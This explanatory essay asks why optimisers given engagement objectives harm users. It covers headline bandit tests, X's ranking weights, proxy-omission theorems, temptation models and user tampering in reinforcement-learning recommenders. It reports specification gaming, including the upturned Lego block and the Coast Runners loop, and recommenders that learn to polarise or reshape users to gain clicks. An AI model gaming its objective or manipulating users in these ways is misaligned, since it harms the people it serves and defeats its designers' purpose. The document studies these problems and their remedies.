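# Why Optimisers Given Simple Objectives Find Strategies That Harm Users

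## How trial and error finds a strategy, and what the score leaves out

An optimiser is any process that tries options, scores each one and keeps those that score higher. The score is its objective. Examples include a learning algorithm that adjusts itself after every click and a company that repeatedly tests changes on its customers and ships whatever wins. Many large websites and apps base their objectives on engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time and return visits. Software can easily count these for every user as they happen, but it is much harder to measure whether an evening on the app did the user any good.

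Critics of social media and many AI safety researchers think that optimisers with objectives this simple end up harming their users. This view combines three claims: that harmful strategies can score well, that learning systems find them, and that deployed systems have harmed people by using them. The evidence for each is different. For example, a mathematical proof might settle whether a harmful strategy can score well without showing whether any real feed has hurt anybody.

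### The loop

Headline testing is about the simplest commercial case. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how Yahoo's front page did it. Editors wrote a few headlines for each article, usually fewer than four. For the first hour after publication, software showed each visitor one of the headlines at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. It then showed everyone the headline with the highest click-through rate (the share of showings that end in a click) for as long as the article ran.

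They then proposed a faster version that uses a method called Thompson sampling. The program keeps two counts for each headline, both starting at one. A click adds one to the first count, and a showing without a click adds one to the second. Together the counts define a probability curve over the headline's true click rate, which starts wide and narrows as data comes in. For each new visitor, the program draws a random number from every headline's curve and displays the headline with the highest draw. A headline with little data has a wide curve, so it still wins some draws and gets more trials, while one with a long, poor record almost never wins. Traffic therefore shifts automatically towards the leading headline. In the version Mao and colleagues chose, the program updates its counts every five minutes and stops after 48 hours. In simulations based on Yahoo's click data, it collected 3.69%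 more clicks than the one-hour test.

The program stores only two numbers per headline. It has no description of the reader, the article or what the words mean, so it has no way to represent an intention to mislead. It also doesn't need a theory of why one headline beats another. Each click adds one to the same counter, whether the reader clicked because the headline was clear, intriguing or deceptive. Mao and colleagues state the goal as the total number of clicks for each article, and the calculation doesn't include whether readers were glad they clicked.

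In research on trial-and-error algorithms, "regret" means the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. In *LOLA* (2024), a method that adds language models to headline tests, that means lost clicks. A program can bring this kind of regret close to zero while its readers wish they had skipped most of the articles they opened.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a news site expects 100,000 visitors and has two headlines for one article. Readers click the plain headline 4% of the time and regret 5% of those clicks. The other headline is a teaser that leaves out the one fact that matters; readers click it 6% of the time and regret 40% of those clicks. The program shows each headline 1,000 times and gets about 40 clicks for the plain one and 60 for the teaser. At these rates, the teaser would come out ahead in roughly 49 out of 50 such trials. The program then shows the teaser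 to the remaining 98,000 visitors.

| Outcome over 98,000 showings | Plain headline | Teaser |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| Regretted clicks | 196 | 2,352 |
| Unregretted clicks | 3,724 | 3,528 |

The score rises by half. Unregretted clicks fall by about 5%, and regretted clicks go up twelvefold.

The program would have chosen the teaser whether readers regretted every click on it or only 10%. At 10%, the teaser would have served them better, with 5,292 unregretted clicks against 3,724. The loop's choice doesn't depend on regret, so it isn't biased towards harm as such. With these click rates, the teaser yields fewer unregretted clicks once readers regret more than about 37% of their clicks on it. If one regretted click cancels out one good one, the threshold drops to 20%. To claim that a real optimiser harms its users, we therefore need to know how often the winning option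 harms people and how badly, and click counts don't measure either.

Whether the loop finds a harmful strategy also depends on the options it has and how well it searches them. Three headlines written by careful editors offer few opportunities for harm, while millions of posts offer far more. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that when an objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit it that a poorer one would miss.

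### Ranking by predicted engagement

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees. It can't try every post on every person, so it predicts how each person will respond. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the social network X assembles its "For You" feed. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, estimates how the user will engage with each, filters out posts that are stale, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements. It ranks the posts by a weighted sum, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) writes as S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k, such as replying, and wₖ is the number of points the platform attaches to that action. In the version the company published in 2023, when it was still called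 Twitter, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a provocative post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, and a pleasant one has a 0.2% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. On those two actions alone, the provocative post scores 0.32 and the pleasant one about 0.23. Li and Gao report that X's August 2026 weights cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the like weight stays at 0.5, the provocative post now scores 0.15 and the pleasant one 0.21, so their order reverses even though the posts and the reader are the same.

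Platforms also find their weights by trial and error. Instagram's feed uses the same kind of sum, and *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tunes it. An automated search adjusts the weights against a few headline metrics, and Meta tests every new term in a randomised trial on live users. For five of the six terms studied, the main measure was the number of sessions, meaning how often people open the app. This tuning acts as a second, slower optimiser alongside the one that learns to predict engagement, and it selects the formula that brings people back.

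These formulas include more than engagement. Twitter's 2023 version gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* counts in its favour. Meta approved one of its six terms because it raised a measure of users' interest in recommended posts, even though it reduced the time people spent in the feed by 0.118%. Meta also requires new terms to pass guardrail metrics. Saying that a large feed maximises only engagement is therefore a simplification, though the description is fair for a headline tester.

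### Proxies, side effects and gaming

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer or the user cares about, as clicks stand in for interest. A side effect is a consequence of the system's behaviour that the objective does not count, such as the time readers wasted on the teaser. Specification gaming means scoring well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues give two examples from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a program that earned points for hitting green blocks along the track circled, hitting the same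 blocks repeatedly, and never finished the race.

Proxies, gaming and side effects are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A proxy can be a good one. The upturned Lego block is an example of gaming with no significant side effect. If a service's purpose is to find films people love, and its viewers lose sleep watching them, that is a side effect but not gaming. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes much the same distinction between "negative side effects", where designers leave out something that turns out to matter, and "reward hacking", where optimisation exploits a loophole.

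Whether the teaser counts as gaming depends on whose purpose we consider. It defeats the purpose of the reader, who wanted to learn something. It also defeats the designer's purpose if the designer meant clicks as a rough sign that a headline describes its article well. But if the site's owner wanted clicks because they sell advertising, the program did what the owner asked, and the reader's wasted time is a side effect.

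The larger debate contains the same ambiguity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes engagement-maximising feeds as specification gaming because they raise time on the platform while spreading misinformation and radicalising users. That label fits only if the platform's owner wanted something other than time on the platform. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, avoids the question of motive by calling the mismatch "functional, not intended", meaning that the systems work as designed, on signals that diverge from what people value. Motive still matters in practice, because a designer will usually want to correct a mistake, while an owner who profits from the result needs some other reason to change it.

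### Three routes to harm

One way an optimiser can harm users is by sacrificing what its objective omits. A page has a limited number of slots and a reader has limited attention, so more of one thing means less of another. The optimiser can give up whatever the score leaves out without losing points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender whose objective includes advertising revenue, which is easy to measure, but omits the well-being of a community because it is extremely hard to measure. They also prove a theorem on when optimising an incomplete objective must eventually leave people worse off. This can happen even if the system reads its users correctly and every click is sincere.

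Optimisers can also harm users when behaviour is a poor guide to what users want. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study of 715 X users in which posts that conflicted with a person's stated values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. People reply to things that anger them, and the ranking counts the reply as interest. Lerman's explanation is that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements, and therefore easier to predict, so a system that learns from behaviour will favour them. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) easily distinguished content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed should put first. Behaviour also reflects habit. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation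 of 0.69 between a viewer's predicted chance of liking a post and how often that viewer had liked posts in the past, so much of the prediction reflects the person's habit rather than the post.

People can give survey answers that flatter themselves, so what they say is not necessarily a better guide to what they want than what they do. But a platform's good intentions are not enough to solve the problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to maximise its users' welfare but observes only their engagement. In the model, some content changes that increase engagement make users happier, and others make them less happy. A change can also raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit, in which case engagement was a bad proxy for the owner's purpose as well.

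A system can also harm users by changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a program scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The program can raise its score by making better predictions, or by making its audience easier to predict, either by shifting people's interests or by driving unpredictable people away. The designers specified the goal but not how to reach it, so the program, in the paper's phrase, "didn't know not to 'cheat'". The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a well-known claim of this kind about feeds that maximise clicks. The headline tester is unlikely to work this way, because it credits each click to the headline on display at that moment. Repeated teasers may well change readers, but that would be a side effect, because no headline's score includes credit for having changed them.

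### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether real systems meet them. A simulation can show that a learning algorithm reaches a harmful strategy in a world that contains one. It also lets researchers change one part and hold the rest fixed. For example, Li and Gao rebuilt X's ranking in software and changed only the rule that combines the predictions, which no outsider can do on the live feed. Their users were simulated, though calibrated on posts from the 2024 US election. Experiments that train language models use a real learner instead of a toy one, but they don't show how often the same thing happens in products.

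Published code can only partly show what a feed is set up to maximise. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in X's 2025 release where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is what actually runs. X released far more in August 2026, including weights, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, but withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

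Even the complete code would not show how the ranking affects people. An audit of a live feed shows what the ranking serves. A trial that randomly switches the ranking on for some users and off for others can show its effects on them for as long as the trial lasts. Surveys and paid experiments come closest to measuring welfare itself, through what people report or would pay. Company records can reveal what a firm measured and how it responded, though outsiders tend to see only what leaks or lawsuits have made public.

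## Mathematical results on objectives that omit what users value

Some of the mathematical results concern objectives that leave out things people value, and others concern users whose behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. In all of them people's tastes stay fixed, so the results don't cover systems that gain by changing what their users want.

### A budget and an incomplete score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world with L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Raising any attribute increases both total value, U, and resource use, C. A state is feasible only if C stays within a fixed limit, so lowering one attribute frees resources for raising others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the optimiser a proxy that counts only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the optimiser changes the world step by step until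 the proxy is as high as possible.

Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

This isn't necessarily bad, since the omitted attributes may matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a feed whose designer cares about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The feed starts as a chronological or random ranking, with plenty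 of diversity and well-being. The numbers below are illustrative, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting total | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

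The proxy rises throughout, while total value rises and then falls, because each attribute uses an amount of the budget equal to its square. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses only 3 units, and cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13, so the early trades add much more value than they remove. After (5, 5, 5, 5), each trade removes more value than it adds.

Total value doesn't drop below its starting level until the proxy reaches 14, which is 99% of its maximum, so a less thorough optimiser would have left these users better off. A feed that began at (1, 1, 5, 5), with about half its budget unused, would gain from the same optimisation because its total would start at only 12. If the designers added diversity to the proxy, the feed would end at about (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), for a total of 17.3. This is less than the possible 20 but better than the start, even though well-being falls to zero.

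### When the theorem guarantees harm

In Theorem 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when pushing any incomplete proxy to its limit brings total value below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This happens if and only if, for every level of total value, the set of states that fit the resource limit and are worth at least that much is compact, ignoring the floors. Roughly, compactness here means that going far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or brings total value below the chosen level.

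The main step of the proof resembles the one for Theorem 1. The set of states worth at least the chosen level is compact, so the proxy has a maximum on it. From the state that reaches this maximum, lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a counted one increases the proxy further. The new state must therefore lie outside the set, which means it is worth less than the chosen level. An optimiser that raises the proxy as far as possible also reaches states worth less than that level.

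The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value it yields per extra unit of resources spent on it. The sets are compact if value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, costs never become negligible, and every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows.

The feed example doesn't strictly qualify. Negative numbers have positive squares, so pushing well-being below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it, and the total in the end state can't fall below 14.14. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives an example that does qualify. People value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. If beauty can't go below zero, the optimiser ends with happiness at about 4.25 and no beauty. That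 is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), worth 6, but slightly better than one of (2, 2), worth 4. If beauty can fall to −10, the optimiser gives up ten more units of it for about 0.07 more happiness, and the total falls to about −5.7.

So the guarantee depends heavily on the floors, and it is weak when an omitted attribute can't get much worse. Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In some cases, maximising the proxy does no harm. If the budget is x + y ≤ 5, value is x + 2y and the proxy is y, then a unit of resources does twice as much good spent on y as on x, however much y there already is, so maximising the proxy also maximises value.

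Neth's alternative condition, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than they were. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The feed at (1, 1, 7, 7) fails it, because a feed with no well-being could still be worth 17.3, as could one with no diversity, yet optimising the two-attribute proxy still lowers the total to 14.1. Applying Actual Balance to a real feed would require arguing that the complete loss of some unmeasured good would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere. That seems easier to argue for users' safety than for variety of topics.

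None of these results gives a speed. They describe where optimisation ends, and a headline test with three options may stop long before that.

### Do the attributes compete for one budget?

Theorem 1 makes the strong assumption that lowering any omitted attribute frees resources the optimiser can spend on a counted one. This is often realistic for the slots and minutes in a feed, but less so for spam filters or faster loading, which can raise both revenue and well-being. In the model, such improvements use slack in the budget, and trade-offs begin when it runs out.

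A platform that can't make money from miserable users has a reason to protect their well-being, but not necessarily the other things they value. Suppose that in the feed example advertising revenue can never exceed community well-being, because people leave unhappy communities. Maximising the same proxy now leads to about (4.1, 8.2, 0, 4.1), with a total of 16.3, slightly above the starting 16. Well-being stays only as high as revenue requires, and diversity still falls to zero because revenue doesn't depend on it.

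The harm also depends on whether making the omitted attribute worse raises the optimiser's score. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulated leisure trips in an invented city. The standard recommenders ranked places mostly by popularity, ratings and fit with the user's interests, and largely ignored the time and money spent getting there. Compared with matched runs without a recommender, they left 39.7% of simulated users worse off and 43.8% better off. Travel costs harmed users, but maximising the score didn't push those costs to an extreme, because places didn't score higher for being farther away. When the recommender made suggestions only if its expected regret was small, the share worse off fell to 31.3%.

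### Limiting impact and revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser to change any omitted attribute. With a suitable proxy, any change that raises the score then also raises total value. In the feed example, the result depends on how many of the 100 units are unused at the start. Starting at (1, 1, 5, 5), the restricted optimiser raises revenue and engagement quality to 5 each and reaches the best possible total, 20. Starting at (1, 1, 7, 7), it can't improve anything, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 units. It does no harm, but the total stays at 16 when 20 is possible.

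In practice, it is difficult for a designer to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly. Guardrail metrics like Meta's are a partial version of this approach, since they cover only what the company already measures.

The other remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and keep the proxy, change it or switch the optimiser off. With no further assumptions, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible increase in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which takes from omitted attributes only what it can use to raise the proxy. They prove that if the proxy contains the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities,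 small increases in the proxy also increase total value.

In the feed example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1 and optimisation should stop, because using the same proxy after that point causes the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the two remedies together can reach the best feasible state, by repeatedly trading the least sensitive attribute against the most sensitive one while holding the others fixed.

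All this requires the optimiser to move slowly compared with the checks and to let people change its objective. Neth raises the more basic problem that the designer must be able to measure every attribute and its effect on total value, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth's weaker suggestion is to optimise the best available proxy and stop when things seem to be getting worse. The designer then only has to tell whether things are getting better or worse. For a feed, that still takes some evidence other than engagement, because engagement rises throughout the example.

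### Counting everything, at the wrong rates

An objective that includes every attribute people value can still differ from true value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such objectives, which it calls "tradeoff proxies". They rise with each attribute, as true value does, but may exchange one attribute for another at different rates.

The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible states are bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads a powerful optimiser to a state worth η or less if and only if the frontier contains such a state. Even the worst point on the frontier is the maximum of some proxy that counts every attribute. In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant's kitchen using a proxy that counts both the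 number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some such proxies would make the agent serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

Suppose the objective in the feed example counts all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement quality a higher weight than the other two. The optimiser then ends with amounts proportional to the weights. At two to one, the total is about 19.0, close to the best possible. At seven to one, the feed ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), a total of 16, which is the same as at the start. At ten to one, the total falls to 15.5. Adding a term for well-being to a ranking formula therefore helps only if its weight is roughly right, though in this example a wide range of weights would help.

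Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but say they don't know how likely training is to produce one. The same is true of another of their theorems, which shows that however closely a proxy is required to match human values on almost every state of a continuous world, some proxy that meets the requirement is catastrophic. They construct one by adding a very narrow spike to the value function at the worst state, and concede that this isn't a natural shape for a learned objective. They recommend research on designs such as quantilizers, which pick from a top share of the options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the feed example, where the damage comes in the last 1% of the proxy, holding back like this would help a great deal.

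### Users who stay longer than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* describes a well-meaning platform that treats time spent as a sign of satisfaction, whereas the proxies discussed so far measured their own attributes correctly. The model splits a user into two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive one, and the user goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective one, whose preferences count as the user's real ones, decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. Viewing each item also means giving up W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead.

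On average the user wants 1/(1 − q) items. After that, impulse holds the user for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring no value and still cost W each. Expected session length T and expected welfare S are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user's reflective side also decides whether to open the app. If S would be negative, the user doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero. The paper's word for p is "moreishness", the quality that makes people keep eating potato chips. An illustrative case has v = 3 and W = 1.

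| Content | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: p = 0, q = 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| Interest lasts longer: p = 0, q = 2/3 | 3 | 6 |
| More moreish: p = 0.5, q = 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Still more moreish: p = 0.75, q = 1/2 | 5 | 1 |
| Limit of what the user accepts: p = 0.8, q = 1/2 | 6 | 0 |
| Beyond the limit: p above 0.8, q = 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Two different changes lengthen sessions from the initial 2 items to 3, but one raises welfare by half and the other cuts it by a quarter. They look the same in a test that records only session length. If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, engagement triples and welfare falls to zero, and then the user quits without warning.

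Content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose each increase in p raises v by the same amount, so that v = 3 + p, with q still at 1/2. Welfare first rises from 4 to a peak of about 4.17 at p = 0.29, then falls to zero at p = 0.85, where sessions average 7.7 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only up to p = 0.29.

The paper proves that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it is either more moreish than the best content, or holds users' interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen without any lapse of self-control, as when a user watches a long series of instructional videos although one short video would have answered the question. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item, maximising engagement comes close to maximising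 welfare. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v always lies within 0.1 of 3 and the ideal session averages two items, the paper's bound implies a welfare loss of less than 0.6, compared with a welfare of about 4.

A platform can look for signs that its content is moreish, such as sessions getting longer while fewer people show up, or users tending to leave as soon as the app suggests a break. Even small surveys can help by showing whether changes that increase engagement also increase reported satisfaction.

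In this model, the user's expected welfare can't fall below zero, because the user foresees the wasted time and stays away when a visit isn't worth it. Maximising engagement takes away everything the user would have gained from the platform, but it doesn't leave the user worse off than if the platform didn't exist. This conclusion assumes that people correctly predict their own lapses, which paid experiments on self-control can test. It also assumes that they choose to visit, but a clip embedded in another site can reach people who never chose to visit the platform.

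### Temptation and the alternative to the feed

A user who doesn't plan ahead can end up worse off with a recommendation platform than without one. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives each item two scores for each user: enrichment (u), what the user really gets from it, and temptation (v), its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score, λu + (1 − λ)v, where λ is the weight on enrichment. The options include the recommended items and one alternative off the platform, such as studying or sleeping.

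This example uses λ = 0.25, a typical value in their simulations, and invented items. A long lecture has enrichment 8 and temptation 2, so its choice score is 3.5. A popular-science show (5 and 6) scores 5.75, and a cat video (2 and 9) scores 7.25. One user's alternative is online gambling (0 and 7), which scores 5.25. Another's is studying for an exam (9 and 3), which scores 4.5. The table shows how much enrichment each user gets.

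| The platform recommends | Alternative is gambling | Alternative is studying |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 0 (gambles) | 9 (studies) |
| Popular-science show | 5 (watches) | 5 (watches) |
| Cat video | 2 (watches) | 2 (watches) |

A platform that ranks by clicks recommends the cat video to both users, which helps the gambler somewhat but leaves the student 7 points worse off than with no platform. Ranking by enrichment alone doesn't help the gambler, who ignores the lecture. The lecture is the best recommendation for the student, because the student turns it down and studies instead. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows everything about its users except which alternative is available at a given moment should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round, counting the cases where the user turns it down. If gambling and studying were equally likely in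 this example, that item would be the popular-science show.

Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items. Where the platform's items were on average more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by users' ratings because it kept people on the platform. Where the alternatives were better, ranking by clicks mostly drew people away from them. The simulations are built on the model, so they illustrate its logic but don't test whether real people choose this way. Anwar and colleagues also think the model suits YouTube or Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same.

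In this model, an extra recommendation can harm users because they will choose a worthless item, if it is tempting enough, over whatever they would otherwise have done. If people always chose what was best for them, they would ignore the item and lose at most a moment's attention.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and the models above cover three of them.

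In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also selects for whatever else goes into the score. The choice score in the temptation model is an example. If enrichment and temptation vary equally across items and are unrelated, then with λ = 0.25 the top-ranked items are still more enriching than average, but by less than their scores suggest. For normally distributed scores, the ranking favours items with below-average enrichment only when the correlation between enrichment and temptation is lower than −1/3. It is therefore important to know how strongly the two are opposed in any real catalogue.

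The extremal variant covers relationships that hold in the ordinary range and break down far outside it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed, for example, the proxy and the total rise together up to (5, 5, 5, 5) and then diverge. Content that becomes more enjoyable and harder to stop consuming at the same time behaves similarly.

In the causal variant, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Satisfied people stay longer, but a feature that makes people stay longer, such as autoplay, won't necessarily satisfy them.

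None of these models includes the adversarial variant, which requires other parties with their own aims, such as publishers who learn which headlines rank highly and write more of them. The models take the range of possible content as given, but on a real platform it changes in response to the ranking. If provocative content ranks higher, writers have a reason to produce more of it, which gives the optimiser more harmful options to find.

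## When a system gains by changing its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that a feed algorithm built to maximise clicks does best by changing its users "so that they become more predictable", since it can then show them things they are likely to click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He lists the consequences as including a resurgence of fascism and possibly the end of the European Union and NATO. According to the New Statesman (2021), he used softer wording in his BBC Reith Lectures, saying that users with extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable".

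In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change its users' preferences, but doubted that current ones do. Because changing people is hard, zdgroff argued, the gain from it should be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already want to click. Another participant, reallyeli, offered the simpler explanation that feeds show people extreme posts because people click on them. These posts may well make people more extreme, but the feed would have shown them even if they had no effect on anyone's views.

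Both accounts predict feeds full of extreme posts, but only a system that gains by changing its users will sometimes give up clicks now to get more later. To tell the two apart, reallyeli suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item that many people will click and a less popular one that polarises the people who click it.

### Recommendation as a series of decisions

Russell's argument needs a system whose reward depends on more than the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set it out formally. They treat recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task in which each choice affects the situation the system faces next. It has five parts:

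- The state is what the system has on record, mainly which recent recommendations the user clicked.
- An action is a post, or a batch of posts, to recommend.
- The reward is a number computed from recorded behaviour, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
- The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its face value, so with γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters.

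A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The horizon is how far into the future that total extends.

The system records people's clicks but not their reasons for clicking. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, two students, Alice and Bob, clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Any accurate model of the feed therefore has to include a hidden variable for what the user thinks and cares about.

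Kasirzadeh and Evans add this variable to a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. Recommendations can now affect rewards by two routes:

recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → hidden opinion → later click → reward

Designers want the system to use the first route. The second exists whenever reading something can change a person's interests or beliefs. The diagram doesn't show how strong that effect is. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This matters to sceptics such as zdgroff, who wanted evidence that feeds change what people want, rather than giving them new information or misinformation.

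### Two definitions of user tampering

A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if one of the system's choices can alter its expected reward by altering that variable. If a particular change to the variable would also increase the expected reward, the system has an instrumental goal to cause that change. For example, a feed rewarded for clicks has an instrumental goal to polarise its users if its posts can polarise them and polarised users click more.

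Kasirzadeh and Evans use these terms to define user tampering in two stages. Tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at some step. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Tampering must be learnable before a system can exploit it. A system may never learn it, but a standard learning algorithm did in their simulation.

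The second definition is hard to apply outside simulations, because nobody can train a feed on real people who don't react to what they read. Like the first, it doesn't mention harm, so it covers more than the word "tampering" suggests. A feed that stopped showing clickbait to keep its users' trust would meet the definition, and so would a maths course that chose easy problems first to build up a taste for harder ones.

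### Why known remedies don't carry over

Kasirzadeh and Evans treat the user as part of the environment, not as the reward function, even though the user's response decides whether a recommendation scores. They therefore call changing the user "transition tampering". In reward-function tampering, a system changes how outcomes turn into reward, for instance by distorting its own estimate of what its designers want. When a feed changes its users, its scoring rule stays the same, so a click is worth 1 both before and after. The system changes the probability that a given post leads to a click.

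The distinction matters because Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proposed remedies for reward-function tampering. Three of these remedies assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on the next state. That assumption fails in a feed, because the user's hidden opinion affects clicks, which the state records. A designer could remove clicks from the state, but the system could not then learn which recommendations work.

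A fourth remedy could carry over in principle. The designer builds an explicit model of the user's preferences and rewards the system for the clicks this model predicts rather than for actual clicks. The system then gains nothing by changing the real user. However, the model goes out of date. If someone takes up politics independently of the feed, a system that relies on the old model will keep showing them very little political content. If the designer updates the model from the person's clicks, the incentive to influence those clicks returns.

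*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a partial solution. Before deploying a new recommender, designers train a model on past interactions to predict how it would change users' preferences. They can then penalise changes outside a set of "safe shifts", such as those that would have happened without interference. The predictions worked well in simulations, but someone still has to decide which shifts are safe.

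### A worked example of the horizon

The numbers in this example mostly come from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. A user clicks on politically agreeable posts with probability 0.4 and on hostile ones with probability 0.1. Each hostile post hardens the user's views, which multiplies the chance of a click on later agreeable posts by 1.1, up to a limit of 0.75. The 1.1 is illustrative, because Kasirzadeh and Evans say only that their multiplier averages more than 1. To maximise clicks, a system should show any hostile posts it uses at the start.

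| Posts in total | Best number of hostile posts | Expected clicks with them | Expected clicks without any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| 12 | 3 | 5.09 | 4.80 |
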